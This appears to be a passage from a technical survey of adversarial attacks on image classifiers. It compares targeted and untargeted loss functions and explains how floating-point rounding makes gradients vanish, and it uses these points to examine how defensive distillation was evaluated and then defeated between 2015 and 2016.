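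Gowal and colleagues found that the losses performed about equally on most models, with the margin loss slightly better on some. Yu and colleagues got mostly similar results when they ran 100 steps of PGD with each loss on 15 defended CIFAR-10 networks, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255. The margin loss was the stronger attack on 12 of the networks, and on 11 of those it lowered robust accuracy by between 0.8 and 2.7 points more than cross-entropy did. The twelfth, a defence based on neural level sets, kept 79.1% accuracy under cross-entropy but only 40.1% under the margin loss, so an evaluation using only cross-entropy would have overstated its robustness by at least 39 points. On five digit classifiers, cross-entropy was the stronger attack, by at most 0.24 points.

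The table gives the direction the attack follows at the logits for each loss. The last column describes the start of an attack on a network that assigns the true label a probability close to 1.

| Loss | Goal it serves | Direction at the logits | Network almost certain of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for $y$, increased | Untargeted | $q_y - 1$ at $y$; $q_k$ at each other class | All entries close to 0 |
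| Cross-entropy for $t$, decreased | Targeted | $1 - q_t$ at $t$; $-q_k$ at each other class | Close to +1 at $t$ and −1 at $y$ |
| Margin loss, increased | Untargeted | +1 at the runner-up; −1 at $y$ | Full size |
| Logit difference, increased | Untargeted, by way of class $t$ | +1 at $t$; −1 at $y$ | Full size |
| Highest other logit minus $z_t$, decreased | Targeted | +1 at $t$; −1 at the highest other class | Full size |
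| Target logit, increased | Targeted | +1 at $t$ | Full size |

When the network is very confident, the direction in the second row is the same as for the logit difference. An attacker who uses cross-entropy with a target therefore starts with almost the same gradient as one who leaves out softmax.

### Carlini and Wagner's seven objectives

The best-known comparison of targeted losses comes from Carlini and Wagner, who tried seven on a network that reads handwritten digits. Their attack has no fixed budget. It looks for a small change $\delta$ by minimising

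$$\lVert \delta \rVert + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$$

The objective $f$ should be zero or negative exactly when the network gives the target label, and the constant $c$ sets the weight of $f$ relative to the size of the change. For each attack, Carlini and Wagner searched for a good $c$ in 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps each. They also compared three ways of keeping pixels between 0 and 1: clipping the picture after each step, clipping it inside the objective, and a change of variables that writes each pixel as $\tfrac12(\tanh w + 1)$, which always lies in that range, and optimises $w$ instead.

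These are their results for 1,000 instances with the change of variables and average targets. The plus sign means negative values count as zero, and $\mathrm{softplus}(a)$ is $\log(1+e^a)$, a smooth version of the same cut-off. The formulas for $f_1$ and $f_5$ are corrected readings.

| Objective | Formula | Success | Mean $L_2$ change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | cross-entropy for $t$, minus a constant | 100% | 4.35 |
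| $f_2$ | $(\max_{i \neq t} q_i - q_t)^+$ | 44% | 3.22 |
| $f_3$ | $\mathrm{softplus}(\max_{i \neq t} q_i - q_t) - \log 2$ | 44% | 3.47 |
| $f_4$ | $(0.5 - q_t)^+$ | 55% | 4.03 |
| $f_5$ | $-\log(2q_t)$ | 100% | 3.58 |
| $f_6$ | $(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t)^+$ | 100% | 3.47 |
| $f_7$ | $\mathrm{softplus}(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t) - \log 2$ | 100% | 3.53 |

$f_6$ differs from $f_2$ only in using logits instead of probabilities, and this change raised the success rate from 44% to 100%, and from 18% to 100% for the hardest targets. The smaller mean change for $f_2$ is not evidence that it works better, because the mean covers only successful attacks. Clipping after each step raised the success rate of $f_2$ to 74% for average targets, but with a mean change of 15.06, more than half the largest change possible in a 784-pixel image. Clipping made little difference to $f_6$, whose mean change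 went from 3.47 to 3.41.

Carlini and Wagner print two formulas that cannot be right. The first, $f_1$, is minus the cross-entropy for the target, plus 1. Minimising it would raise the cross-entropy and move the picture away from the target. An earlier draft of the paper has the same formula with the true class in place of the target, for an untargeted goal, and there the sign is correct. They probably kept the sign by accident when they rewrote the objectives for targets. The second, $f_5$, is $-\log(2q_t - 2)$, which is undefined because $2q_t - 2$ is never positive. The draft has $-\log(2 - 2q_y)$, which reaches zero when the true class's probability falls to one half. The natural targeted counterpart is $-\log(2q_t)$, which reaches zero when the target's probability rises to one half.

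With these corrections, $f_1$ and $f_5$ differ only by a constant and have the same gradient, since $-\log(2q_t)$ is the cross-entropy for $t$ minus $\log 2$. Carlini and Wagner remark that the constants they added do not affect the result. Yet attacks using $f_1$ needed larger changes than those using $f_5$ in all nine combinations of target difficulty and pixel method, by roughly 20 to 30%. Either one of the corrections does not match the objective they ran, or the two sets of runs differed in some other way.

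The results give some support to reading $f_5$ as targeted cross-entropy. By the formula of Barron and colleagues, the cross-entropy for $t$ is the softplus of $\log\sum_{i \neq t} e^{z_i} - z_t$. Replacing the logarithm of the sum with the largest logit gives $f_7$, apart from the constant. If the reading is right, $f_5$ and $f_7$ should perform similarly, and they did, with mean changes of 3.58 and 3.53. It would also mean that targeted cross-entropy never failed and needed changes only 3% larger than the best logit objective did.

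### Did cross-entropy have a tiny gradient?

Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy ($f_1$) the worst performer of the seven losses, but it was the worst only among the four that always succeeded. They attribute its poor performance to its gradient. A step away from the original picture increases the size of the change, so it lowers the total loss only if $c$ times the fall in $f$ is larger than that increase. This means $c$ must exceed one over the slope of $f$. They argue that for $f_1$ and $f_4$ this slope is tiny near the original picture, which requires an enormous $c$, and that it then grows exponentially, so the same $c$ makes later steps too greedy. In their measurements, the average gradient of $f_1$ was $2^{-20}$, about a millionth, around the original picture and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. The average $c$ for $f_4$ was $10^6$. For $f_6$, attacks rarely succeeded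 with $c$ below 0.1 and always succeeded with $c$ above 1.

A two-class network, with classes $y$ and $t$, is enough to check the argument. The table gives the size of each loss's slope with respect to the gap between the true and target logits as that gap shrinks to zero.

| $z_t - z_y$ | $q_t$ | Slope of $q_t$ | Slope of $-\log q_y$ (untargeted) | Slope of $-\log q_t$ (targeted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
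| −14 | 0.0000008 | 0.0000008 | 0.0000008 | 1.00 |
| −7 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The explanation fits $f_4$, which uses the raw probability $q_t$. It also fits $f_2$ and $f_3$, because the probabilities of both the true class and the target are nearly flat at the start. It does not fit targeted cross-entropy, $-\log q_t$, because taking the logarithm divides the slope by $q_t$, which cancels the factor that made it small. The slope of this loss starts near 1 and halves on the way to the boundary, which should suit a fixed $c$ well.

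The measured gradients for $f_1$ are closer to the values in the untargeted column, which rise from about a millionth to one half. The gradients were measured at the pixels, so they also include the network's own derivatives, which could have grown between the original picture and the adversarial example. But Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit changes almost linearly between the two, with a correlation above 0.9, so these derivatives are unlikely to have grown by a factor of half a million. Carlini and Wagner may have measured the loss for the true label, or a raw probability, but the published formulas do not show which.

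The earlier draft gives another reason why cross-entropy performs poorly. In its untargeted attacks, cross-entropy needed a mean perturbation of 2.03 with the change of variables, compared with 1.11 for the logit objective $f_6$. According to the draft, after the network has misclassified the image, the attack can keep increasing the cross-entropy for the true label without limit by moving further from the original. The logit objective is zero after success, so only the size of the perturbation then matters. This explanation is sound for the untargeted loss, whose multiplier $1 - q_y$ grows towards 1 after success. It is weaker for the targeted loss, which cannot fall below zero and whose gradient fades as the target's probability approaches 1.

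*A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still credits Carlini and Wagner with the observation that the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes. At the start of an attack on a confident network, this happens when the loss is computed with the true label, but with a wrong label the gradient at the logits is close to its largest possible size.

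## Why the untargeted gradient vanishes and the targeted one does not

A sign attack can use even a tiny gradient, but it fails when the computer stores the gradient as zero or with the wrong sign. Both can happen to the untargeted gradient of a very confident network because of how standard programs calculate the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits.

### Two examples in 32-bit arithmetic

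Suppose a three-class network gives a picture the logits 20, 0 and −2, and class 1 is the true class. The program subtracts the largest logit from each, leaving 0, −20 and −22. It exponentiates these to get 1, $2.1\times10^{-9}$ and $2.8\times10^{-10}$, and divides each by their sum to get the probabilities. To get the gradient, it subtracts 1 from the probability of the stated label. A second network ranks the classes in the same order, but its logits are ten times as large.

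| Gradient at the logits | Logits 20, 0, −2 | Logits 200, 0, −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for class 1 (untargeted), exact | $(-2.3\times10^{-9},\ 2.1\times10^{-9},\ 2.8\times10^{-10})$ | $(-1.4\times10^{-87},\ 1.4\times10^{-87},\ 2.9\times10^{-96})$ |
| Loss for class 1 (untargeted), computed | $(0,\ 2.1\times10^{-9},\ 2.8\times10^{-10})$ | $(0,\ 0,\ 0)$ |
| Loss for class 3 (targeted), computed | $(1,\ 2.1\times10^{-9},\ -1)$ | $(1,\ 0,\ -1)$ |

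In the first network, the exact sum of the exponentials is 1.0000000023. The next 32-bit number above 1 is about 1.00000012, so the computer stores the sum as 1. The computed probability of class 1 is then exactly 1, and subtracting 1 makes that class's entry in the gradient 0. The other two entries stay nonzero because the program never adds them to a much larger number, and 32-bit numbers are more finely spaced near 0 than near 1. In the second network, the exponentials $e^{-200}$ and $e^{-220}$ are too small to store, so every entry is 0.

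The same rounding occurs in the targeted loss. For class 3, the program subtracts 1 from $2.8\times10^{-10}$ and gets −1 instead of −0.99999999972. This error is less than a billionth of the answer, whereas rounding for class 1 reduced the whole answer to zero.

An untargeted sign step leaves the picture unchanged with the second network. With the first, it changes the picture but can push pixels the wrong way. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the true logit at a rate of 3 and the class 2 logit at a rate of 1. The exact slope of the untargeted loss is $-5.0\times10^{-9}$, so the attack should darken the pixel. The computed slope omits the true logit's contribution and is $+2.1\times10^{-9}$, so the attack brightens the pixel and raises the true logit further above the class 2 logit. The attack also changes pixels that raise all three logits equally, which has no effect on the probabilities.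 The slope for such a pixel should be zero because the exact gradient entries for the logits sum to zero, but the computed entries do not.

The loss values explain why the two gradients differ so much. For class 1, the cross-entropy of the first network is $2.3\times10^{-9}$, almost at its minimum of 0, where the curve is nearly flat. For class 3, it is 22 in the first network and 220 in the second. When the loss is that large, it falls by almost exactly 1 for each unit the gap between the two logits shrinks.

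### Where the rounding starts

In October 2026 Barron and colleagues located the points at which standard programs lose these entries. They measure confidence by the margin $m$, which is how far the true logit leads all the others together, or $-s$ in their formula for cross-entropy above. For the logits 20, 0 and −2 it is 19.9. The true-class entry turns to zero when $e^{-m}$ is too small to change the number 1. A format that keeps $p$ significant binary digits drops anything below about $2^{-p}$ when adding it to 1, so the threshold is $p \log 2$:

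| Number format | Significant binary digits | Margin at which the true-class entry becomes 0 | Probability left for all wrong classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 8 | 5.5 | 0.4% |
| 32-bit | 24 | 16.6 | $6\times10^{-8}$ |
| 64-bit | 53 | 36.7 | $10^{-16}$ |

The first row uses bf16, a 16-bit format common in training large networks. When the loss is computed in bf16, the true-class entry vanishes once the network is about 99.6% sure, and many undefended classifiers are that sure of easy pictures. In 32-bit arithmetic, the entry vanishes only when the network's own estimate of its chance of being wrong is less than one in 16 million.

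The entries for the other classes stay nonzero up to a much larger margin, about 88 in 32-bit arithmetic. Yu and colleagues put the limit at 103.3. The figures differ because 32-bit numbers keep full precision only down to about $10^{-38}$, or $e^{-88}$. Between there and about $10^{-45}$, or $e^{-103.3}$, they have fewer digits, and some systems store them as zero. For 64-bit numbers Yu and colleagues give a limit of 744.4, so switching to 64-bit arithmetic would make the second and third entries nonzero for the logits 200, 0 and −20, but the true-class entry would still be 0.

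Barron and colleagues study training and do not mention attacks, so applying their thresholds to attacks is an inference. The inference is fairly safe because an attacker normally uses the same loss function as training, and the function rounds the same way whether the program then adjusts weights or pixels. Barron and colleagues demonstrate the fault in the framework JAX with the logits 9, −9 and −9. JAX's standard functions return 0 for both the loss and the true-class entry of the gradient, although the exact entry is about $-3\times10^{-8}$.

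The gradient at the pixels can vanish at a somewhat smaller margin than the gradient at the logits, because backpropagation multiplies it by further numbers. In one training run by Barron and colleagues, which used a loss function rewritten to avoid the first kind of rounding, the gradients underflowed at a margin of 81.2 instead of 88. They note that such large margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training. So in 32-bit arithmetic, the problem arises mainly when a defence enlarges the logits or the task is very easy, as with the ballot bubbles.

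### With two classes, only rounding separates the losses

If there are only two classes, $y$ and $t$, the untargeted attack increases the loss for $y$ and the targeted attack decreases the loss for $t$. The directions they follow are

$$\nabla_x L(x,y) = q_t\,\nabla_x(z_t - z_y), \qquad -\nabla_x L(x,t) = q_y\,\nabla_x(z_t - z_y)$$

The targeted and untargeted gradients are both multiples of the gradient of the logit difference. The targeted one is larger by a factor of $q_y/q_t$, which equals $e^{z_y - z_t}$, so a gap of 20 between the logits makes it 485 million times as large. But multiplying a gradient by a positive number does not change its sign, so in exact arithmetic FGSM and TGSM would produce identical images. Targeted and untargeted PGD with sign steps would too, if both started from the same point.

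Katzir and Elovici were therefore right to expect the two attacks to behave alike on two digits, but the computer's arithmetic made them differ. They explain the difference with a limit. As the distillation temperature (a training setting that makes the logits larger) rises, the true-class entry of the untargeted gradient tends to 0 and the target's entry of the targeted gradient tends to −1. This limit alone cannot explain why a sign attack fails, because the exact slopes still have the right signs at any finite temperature. The attack fails because, as Katzir and Elovici also mention, the untargeted slopes become too small for a 32-bit number to represent when the temperature is high enough.

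In their plots, the distilled network's two logits for an unaltered picture were nearly opposite, so if one was 50, the other was about −50. If small changes to the pixels preserve this pattern, anything that raises $z_t$ lowers $z_y$ by the same amount. An untargeted gradient that has lost only its true-class entry would then still have the right sign at every pixel, so FGSM should work. Since FGSM mostly failed, the underflow had probably set the other entry to zero as well. When the loss is computed from the logits, this requires a gap of about 88 or more between them.

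### With more classes, the directions differ too

For any number of classes, each gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of logit differences:

$$\nabla_x L(x,y) = \sum_{k\neq y} q_k\,\nabla_x(z_k - z_y), \qquad -\nabla_x L(x,t) = \sum_{k\neq t} q_k\,\nabla_x(z_t - z_k)$$

When the network is nearly certain of the true class, all the weights in the untargeted sum are small, but the targeted sum has one large weight, $q_y$, on the difference $z_t - z_y$.

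The untargeted sum also weights the wrong classes unequally. For the logits 20, 0 and −2, class 2 receives 88% of the weight and class 3 receives 12%. When the logits are ten times as large, class 3's share drops to about two billionths. So even in exact arithmetic, an untargeted attack on a very confident network is almost the same as a targeted attack on the runner-up class, unless two wrong classes tie for second place, in which case they share the weight equally.

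The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. At the logits of the first network, the exact untargeted direction has a cosine of 0.99 with the targeted direction for class 2 and 0.59 with the one for class 3. For the second network, the cosines are 1.00 and 0.50. Targeting class 2 would therefore recover nearly the same step that the untargeted attack lost to rounding. Targeting class 3 also gives a usable gradient, but it points in a different direction, and the attack may or may not reach that class within the budget.

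The targeted gradient at the logits also has a guaranteed minimum size. Until the attack succeeds, some other class is at least as probable as the target, so $q_t$ is at most one half. The target's entry, $q_t - 1$, therefore lies between −1 and −1/2. This holds for every network that ends in softmax, however large its logits are. The bound does not apply to the second factor of the gradient, the response of the logits to the pixels, which a defence might still flatten.

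The same bound rules out Katzir and Elovici's claim that distillation typically increases the gradient for the target by several orders of magnitude compared with an ordinary network. An ordinary network that gives the target a probability of 1% already has an entry of −0.99, and distillation can only bring it to −1. Any growth in the slopes at the pixels comes from the second factor, because larger logits usually change faster as the pixels change.

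### The targeted loss has to start from the logits

So far the program has worked directly from the logits, with a formula in which the logarithm and the exponential cancel. A program can instead compute and store the probabilities, then take the logarithm of the target's probability. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but in the second the stored probability may have been rounded to zero.

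For the loss $-\log q_3$, such a program multiplies $-1/q_3$, the slope of the loss with respect to $q_3$, by the slopes of $q_3$ with respect to the logits. In the first example, $1/q_3$ is about $3.6\times10^9$ and the largest slopes of $q_3$ are about $2.8\times10^{-10}$, so their product has the correct size, 1. In the second example, $q_3$ has underflowed to 0, so the program multiplies infinity by zero and the result is undefined.

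Programmers often avoid taking the logarithm of zero by replacing any probability below a floor, say $10^{-7}$, with the floor itself. This prevents the error but also makes the gradient zero, because a small change in the logits leaves the replaced value unchanged. The gradient is lost even in the first example, where the stored probability was small but usable.

| How the program computes the loss for class 3 | Logits 20, 0, −2 | Logits 200, 0, −20 |
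|---|---|---|
| Directly from the logits | About (1, 0, −1) | (1, 0, −1) |
| Logarithm of the stored probability | About (1, 0, −1) | Undefined |
| Logarithm of the stored probability, with a floor of $10^{-7}$ | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Software developers know the danger of computing gradients from softmax probabilities. TensorFlow's *tf.raw_ops.SoftmaxCrossEntropyWithLogits* documents a single operation that takes logits, "not probabilities", and returns both the loss and the gradient to backpropagate. The *C++ API* documentation for Caffe2, another framework, describes a similar combined operation as more numerically stable than separate softmax and cross-entropy steps. The source code of the attack library CleverHans warns that softmax probabilities "are prone to gradient masking" and provides a separate function for attacks to get the logits.

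Computing the untargeted loss from the logits does not stop its gradient from vanishing, since the zeros in the first table were computed that way. The attacker has to choose another label or another loss. SecML-Torch's tutorial *Defeating Zero Gradients* changes the loss to attack a distilled digit classifier. Untargeted PGD with cross-entropy fooled the classifier on none of three test images, while the same attack with a logit difference fooled it on all three.

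### A targeted attack that failed

The need to start from the logits may explain a contradiction in the literature. Carlini and Wagner define the fast gradient sign attack with a target label, using the TGSM formula above, and report that it failed on distilled networks because the gradients were almost always zero. The next year Ross and Doshi-Velez found that TGSM had usable gradients on such networks, and Katzir and Elovici later found the same. If all three teams ran the same calculation, they should have agreed, because a targeted cross-entropy gradient computed from the logits cannot be zero at the logits before the attack succeeds.

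The most likely explanation for the discrepancy is that Carlini and Wagner's program took the logarithm of stored probabilities. They write the cross-entropy as a function of $F$, the network including softmax, and trace the failure to wrong-class outputs of $F$ so small that they round to 0 as 32-bit numbers. The same problem made L-BFGS fail, an older targeted attack that also used cross-entropy. L-BFGS worked again when they gave it an objective built from logits, or when they divided the logits by the distillation temperature before softmax. In the second example above, dividing by 100 gives logits of 2, 0 and −0.2. Class 3 then has a probability of 0.09, which does not round to 0, so its logarithm is finite.

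They may instead have used the true label in the loss, despite the printed formula. The true-label gradient vanishes even in a program that starts from the logits, and dividing the logits would fix that too. This would also fit the tiny gradients they measured for cross-entropy on an undefended network, which looked more like those of the untargeted loss. But the text of their definition is evidence against this.

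Ross and Doshi-Velez's results provide some indirect evidence that their TensorFlow program computed the logarithms of the probabilities from the logits. On their distilled networks, the probabilities of the wrong classes vanished, yet the input gradients of the logarithms of those probabilities were the largest of any network they tested. A program that took logarithms of probabilities already stored as zero would not produce such gradients. The other possible explanation is that the probabilities were very small but not stored as zero. Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of the fast gradient sign attack, so the code of public libraries such as CleverHans does not show how theirs handled the loss.

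In one well-documented case, a targeted attack failed because it used probabilities instead of logits. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes one or two pixels at a time, choosing those that raise the score of the target class and lower the scores of the others. It originally used the logits, but the inventors of defensive distillation confirmed to Carlini and Wagner that they had switched it to the softmax outputs when they tested their defence.

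Distillation blocks both parts of JSMA, the one that lowers the true class and the one that raises the target class. Katzir and Elovici treat JSMA as an exception to their rule that targeted attacks succeed, and they attribute its failure to the first part, whose gradient distillation removes. The second part fails because JSMA uses the slope of the probability $q_t$ itself, which is $q_t(1-q_t)$ with respect to the target's logit. Taking the logarithm of $q_t$ would cancel the small factor $q_t$, but JSMA does not do this. In the two examples the slope is $2.8\times10^{-10}$ and 0.

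JSMA also fails on distilled networks when it uses logits, but for a different reason. This version gives equal weight to changes in every logit, even changes that hardly affect the probabilities. If changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, the attack does not select that pixel. Enlarging all the logits magnifies such irrelevant changes.

Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why the fast gradient sign attack still failed after they divided the logits by the temperature, which repaired L-BFGS. Rounding cannot be the cause, because the division brings the probabilities back into range. Part of the reason may be that the attack takes a single step, which often misses a chosen target. On their undefended networks, it reached a random target for 42% of handwritten digits and 51% of CIFAR-10 pictures, and almost never reached the hardest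 target. Carlini and Wagner also count only pictures that receive the target label, whereas Ross and Doshi-Velez count any loss of accuracy. But the attack reached the easiest target for nearly every picture on undefended networks, so its tendency to miss targets would not alone explain a complete failure.

### Before and after success

Once a targeted attack succeeds, its own gradient shrinks and becomes subject to the same rounding. Suppose a targeted attack on the first network has continued until the logits are −2, 0 and 20, so the network now predicts class 3. The exact gradient of the loss for class 3 is $(2.8\times10^{-10},\ 2.1\times10^{-9},\ -2.3\times10^{-9})$, and in 32-bit arithmetic the last entry is 0. The gradient of the loss for the true class, which had vanished before the attack, is now about (−1, 0, 1).

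In July 2025, Yu and colleagues analysed rounding errors in untargeted and targeted attacks, each before and after the attack succeeds, which gives four phases. In each phase they write the gradient as a weighted sum of differences between neighbouring logits, as in their three-class formula above. They then find the smallest weight among the differences the attack needs to change. Dividing the largest rounding error of the number format by this weight, and by the size of the corresponding gradient, gives an upper bound on the relative error.

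The table shows their method applied to the example. Here $q_{(1)}$ is the probability of the class that currently has the highest logit. The weight in the third row is corrected, as explained below.

| Phase | Position of the label used in the loss | Smallest relevant weight | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, before success | Highest | $1 - q_{(1)}$ | $2.3\times10^{-9}$ |
| Untargeted, after success | Below the highest | $q_{(1)}$ | About 1 |
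| Targeted, before success | Below the highest | $q_{(1)}$ | About 1 |
| Targeted, after success | Highest | $1 - q_{(1)}$ | $2.3\times10^{-9}$ |

The four phases therefore reduce to two cases. The gradient shrinks when the loss uses the label the network already predicts, and it stays large when the loss uses a different label.

Yu and colleagues take the largest 32-bit rounding error to be $2^{-23}$, or about $1.2\times10^{-7}$. If the relevant logit difference has a gradient of size 1, their bound before success is about 50 times the true value for the untargeted loss and about a ten-millionth of it for the targeted loss. The untargeted bound is too high for some entries. An error of $2^{-23}$ is realistic when the program adds a tiny number to 1 or subtracts 1 from a probability, but it is far too large for the wrong-class entries, which the program calculates near zero, where 32-bit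 numbers are much more precise. In the example, those entries are accurate to about seven digits, while the true-class entry is lost completely.

For the targeted phase before success, Yu and colleagues give the smallest weight as $q_{(1)} - q_t$, but it should be $q_{(1)}$. Their derivation subtracts the target's probability twice, once in the factor $1 - q_t$ and again in a sum that should exclude the target. With two classes, the weight on $\nabla_x(z_t - z_y)$ is exactly $q_y$, which is 0.5 when the classes tie. Their expression gives zero at the tie, which would mean that the targeted gradient vanishes just as the attack is about to succeed.

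The slip makes almost no difference at the start of an attack on a confident network, where $q_t$ is close to zero, but it matters nearer the decision boundary. Yu and colleagues plot a ten-class example in which the two highest logits are 3.8 and 3.6. If the target is the class with 3.6, their expression gives a weight of 0.08, while the correct weight is 0.43. The untargeted weight is 0.57, slightly more than the correct targeted weight, so the targeted loss has no advantage in precision when the network's confidence is this low.

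They use the analysis to choose how much to scale the logits before computing the loss. They test only untargeted attacks, which they list as a limitation, so the targeted half of the analysis is untested.

The targeted gradient fades once the attack succeeds, but this matters only to an attacker who continues in order to fool other networks. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) observe in *S⁴ST* that in a plain iterated attack, the first network's confidence in the target quickly approaches 1, and the picture then becomes fitted to that network and does not fool others well.

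Yet Liu and colleagues' own measurements suggest that the small gradient is only part of the problem. They averaged the gradient's size over 900 attack steps and 1,000 pictures, each with a different target, while applying various random transformations to the pictures. They compared this average with the rise in the target's probability on other networks. When they varied the strength of one kind of transformation, larger gradients often went with better transfer, but the relation was weak across different kinds. Attacks using losses designed to keep the gradient from fading also transferred poorly unless they included such transformations.

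## Defensive distillation as the test case

Defensive distillation produces networks with very large logits. Between 2015 and 2019, several teams attacked these networks with both targeted and untargeted losses. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method and reported that it cut the success rate of a strong attack on handwritten digits from 95.89% to 0.45%. Less than a year later, Carlini and Wagner published attacks that succeeded on every image.

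### Teacher, soft labels and student

Engineers originally used distillation to shrink networks. A large network, the teacher, assigns each training picture a probability for every class, and a smaller one, the student, learns to reproduce these probabilities, called soft labels. Soft labels carry more information than the correct answer alone. If the teacher gives a badly written 7 a probability of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", the student also learns that the two shapes are alike.

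Defensive distillation gives the student the same architecture as the teacher, so nothing shrinks. It also adds a temperature $T$ to the softmax function:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. With logits 5, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 at $T = 1$, and 0.415, 0.307 and 0.278 at $T = 10$. The defender proceeds in four steps:

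1. Train the teacher on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run the teacher on the training pictures at the same temperature and keep its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train the student on the soft labels, again at that temperature.
4. Set the student's temperature to 1 and use it to classify new pictures.

Papernot and colleagues expected the student to be smoother than an ordinary network, meaning that small changes to a picture would change its probabilities less. They argued that for fixed logits, raising the temperature reduces the slopes of the probabilities. This holds only once the temperature is high enough. With two classes whose logits are 10 apart, raising $T$ from 1 to 5 increases the change in each probability per unit of the gap from about 0.00005 to about 0.02. The argument also does not cover the last step, when the temperature returns to 1.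 They wrote that the lower sensitivity should remain in the weights, but called this an intuition that needed further analysis.

### Why the logits grow

The training loss depends on the logits $z$ only through $z/T$, so a network trained at $T = 100$ needs logits 100 times as large as one trained at $T = 1$ to give the same probabilities. With two classes, a student that gives the correct class a probability of 0.999 needs a gap of 6.9 between the logits at $T = 1$ and a gap of 691 at $T = 100$. When the defender sets the temperature back to 1 after training at $T = 100$, the gap is still 691, and the probability of the wrong class falls from 0.001 to about $10^{-300}$.

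Softmax then makes the student's probabilities barely change when a pixel changes, even though the logits still do. If the logits are 100 times as large as an ordinary network's, they also change 100 times as fast.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured how much distillation increases the logits of digit classifiers. The mean $L_1$ norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) was 5.8 without distillation and 482 with distillation at $T = 100$, an increase by a factor of 83 rather than the full 100. If every logit grew by this factor, a lead of only 1.25 for the true class would become 104, just past the point where Yu and colleagues find that 32-bit exponentials underflow to zero.

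The original paper already showed the effect. Papernot and colleagues averaged the network's confidence over CIFAR-10 pictures, counting misclassified pictures as zero, and got 81.06% at $T = 20$. The network's accuracy was 81.39%, so its average confidence in its correct answers must have been about 99.6%.

Katzir and Elovici tested whether the soft labels matter. They trained a single network at a high temperature, without a teacher, and then set the temperature to 1. They report, without giving figures, that on both MNIST (the standard collection of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 this network was about as accurate and as resistant to attacks as one trained with full defensive distillation. This suggests that the change of temperature produces the apparent robustness, and that the knowledge passed from teacher to student adds little.

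### The claims of 2015

Papernot and colleagues tested their defence with JSMA, the targeted attack that changes a few pixels at a time. They took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to make the network classify each image as each of the nine wrong classes, which gave 900 attempts per network. An attempt failed if the network still didn't choose the target class after the attack had changed 112 input values, or 14% of the pixels in a digit image.

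| Training temperature | JSMA success, digits | JSMA success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The defence lowered accuracy only slightly. At $T = 20$, the digit classifier was right on 99.05% of unaltered test pictures, compared with 99.51% without distillation.

They also measured the gradients that the attack uses, on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. The average gradient magnitude was below $10^{-40}$ for 8 pictures without distillation and for 7,908 at $T = 100$. They describe this as a reduction by a factor of more than $10^{30}$ and treat it as evidence of a smoother network. But they computed in 32-bit arithmetic, which can barely represent numbers that small, so for most pictures JSMA had almost no information for ranking the pixels.

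Their measure of robustness has a similar weakness. They estimated the smallest share of pixels that an attacker must change, which for digits rose from 1.55% to 14.08% with distillation. The estimate counts the pixels that JSMA changed, and JSMA stops after changing 14.3% of the image. If almost every attempt reached that limit, the average would be about 14% however close the adversarial examples were, so the figure probably depends more on the limit than on the network.

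Papernot and colleagues warned that other attacks, including FGSM, might still work. They also wrote that their defence "does not start an arms race", because existing attacks were designed to be nearly optimal against any model and the researchers saw no clear way for an attacker to adapt.

### The exchange of 2016

Carlini and Wagner made three small changes to JSMA: they divided the logits by $T$ before softmax, simplified the score that ranks the pixels, and changed one pixel at a time instead of two. Against a digit classifier distilled at $T = 100$, the adapted attack reached its target for 96.4% of pictures and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it reached its target for 86%. They caution that this comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but the results give no sign that distillation made the network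 harder to fool.

The inventors of the defence followed with a short note dated 19 July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016), which does not mention the adapted attack. They ran FGSM on all 10,000 test digits with a budget of 0.3. It fooled an ordinary network on 88.03% of them, and a network distilled at $T = 100$ on fewer than 1.5%. They do not say which label they used in the loss. It was probably the true one, because Carlini and Wagner's one-step targeted attack reached a random target for only 42% of digits on an ordinary network of the same design.

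The note shows that FGSM failed, which nobody disputed. It does not show that a budget of 0.3 was too small to fool the network. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which appeared the following month, Carlini and Wagner attacked networks distilled at the same temperature with their logit objective. They reached every target, and on digits the easiest target needed an average $L_\infty$ change of 0.14, less than half the budget in the note. The table gives their results for random targets, with a success rate of 100% throughout:

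| Average change needed | Ordinary network | Distilled at $T = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, $L_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| Digits, $L_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is fair for the MNIST digits, but on CIFAR-10 the attacks needed about 80% more change than on the undistilled network, so distillation may have helped a little. Even so, the change was only 0.023, which is less than 6 brightness levels out of 255.

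Carlini and Wagner also trained digit classifiers at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate dropped quickly with rising temperature, as in the 2015 experiments. But temperature had a correlation of only −0.05 with the average distance to the adversarial examples found by their own $L_2$ attack. So a higher temperature made JSMA fail more often without moving the adversarial examples further away.
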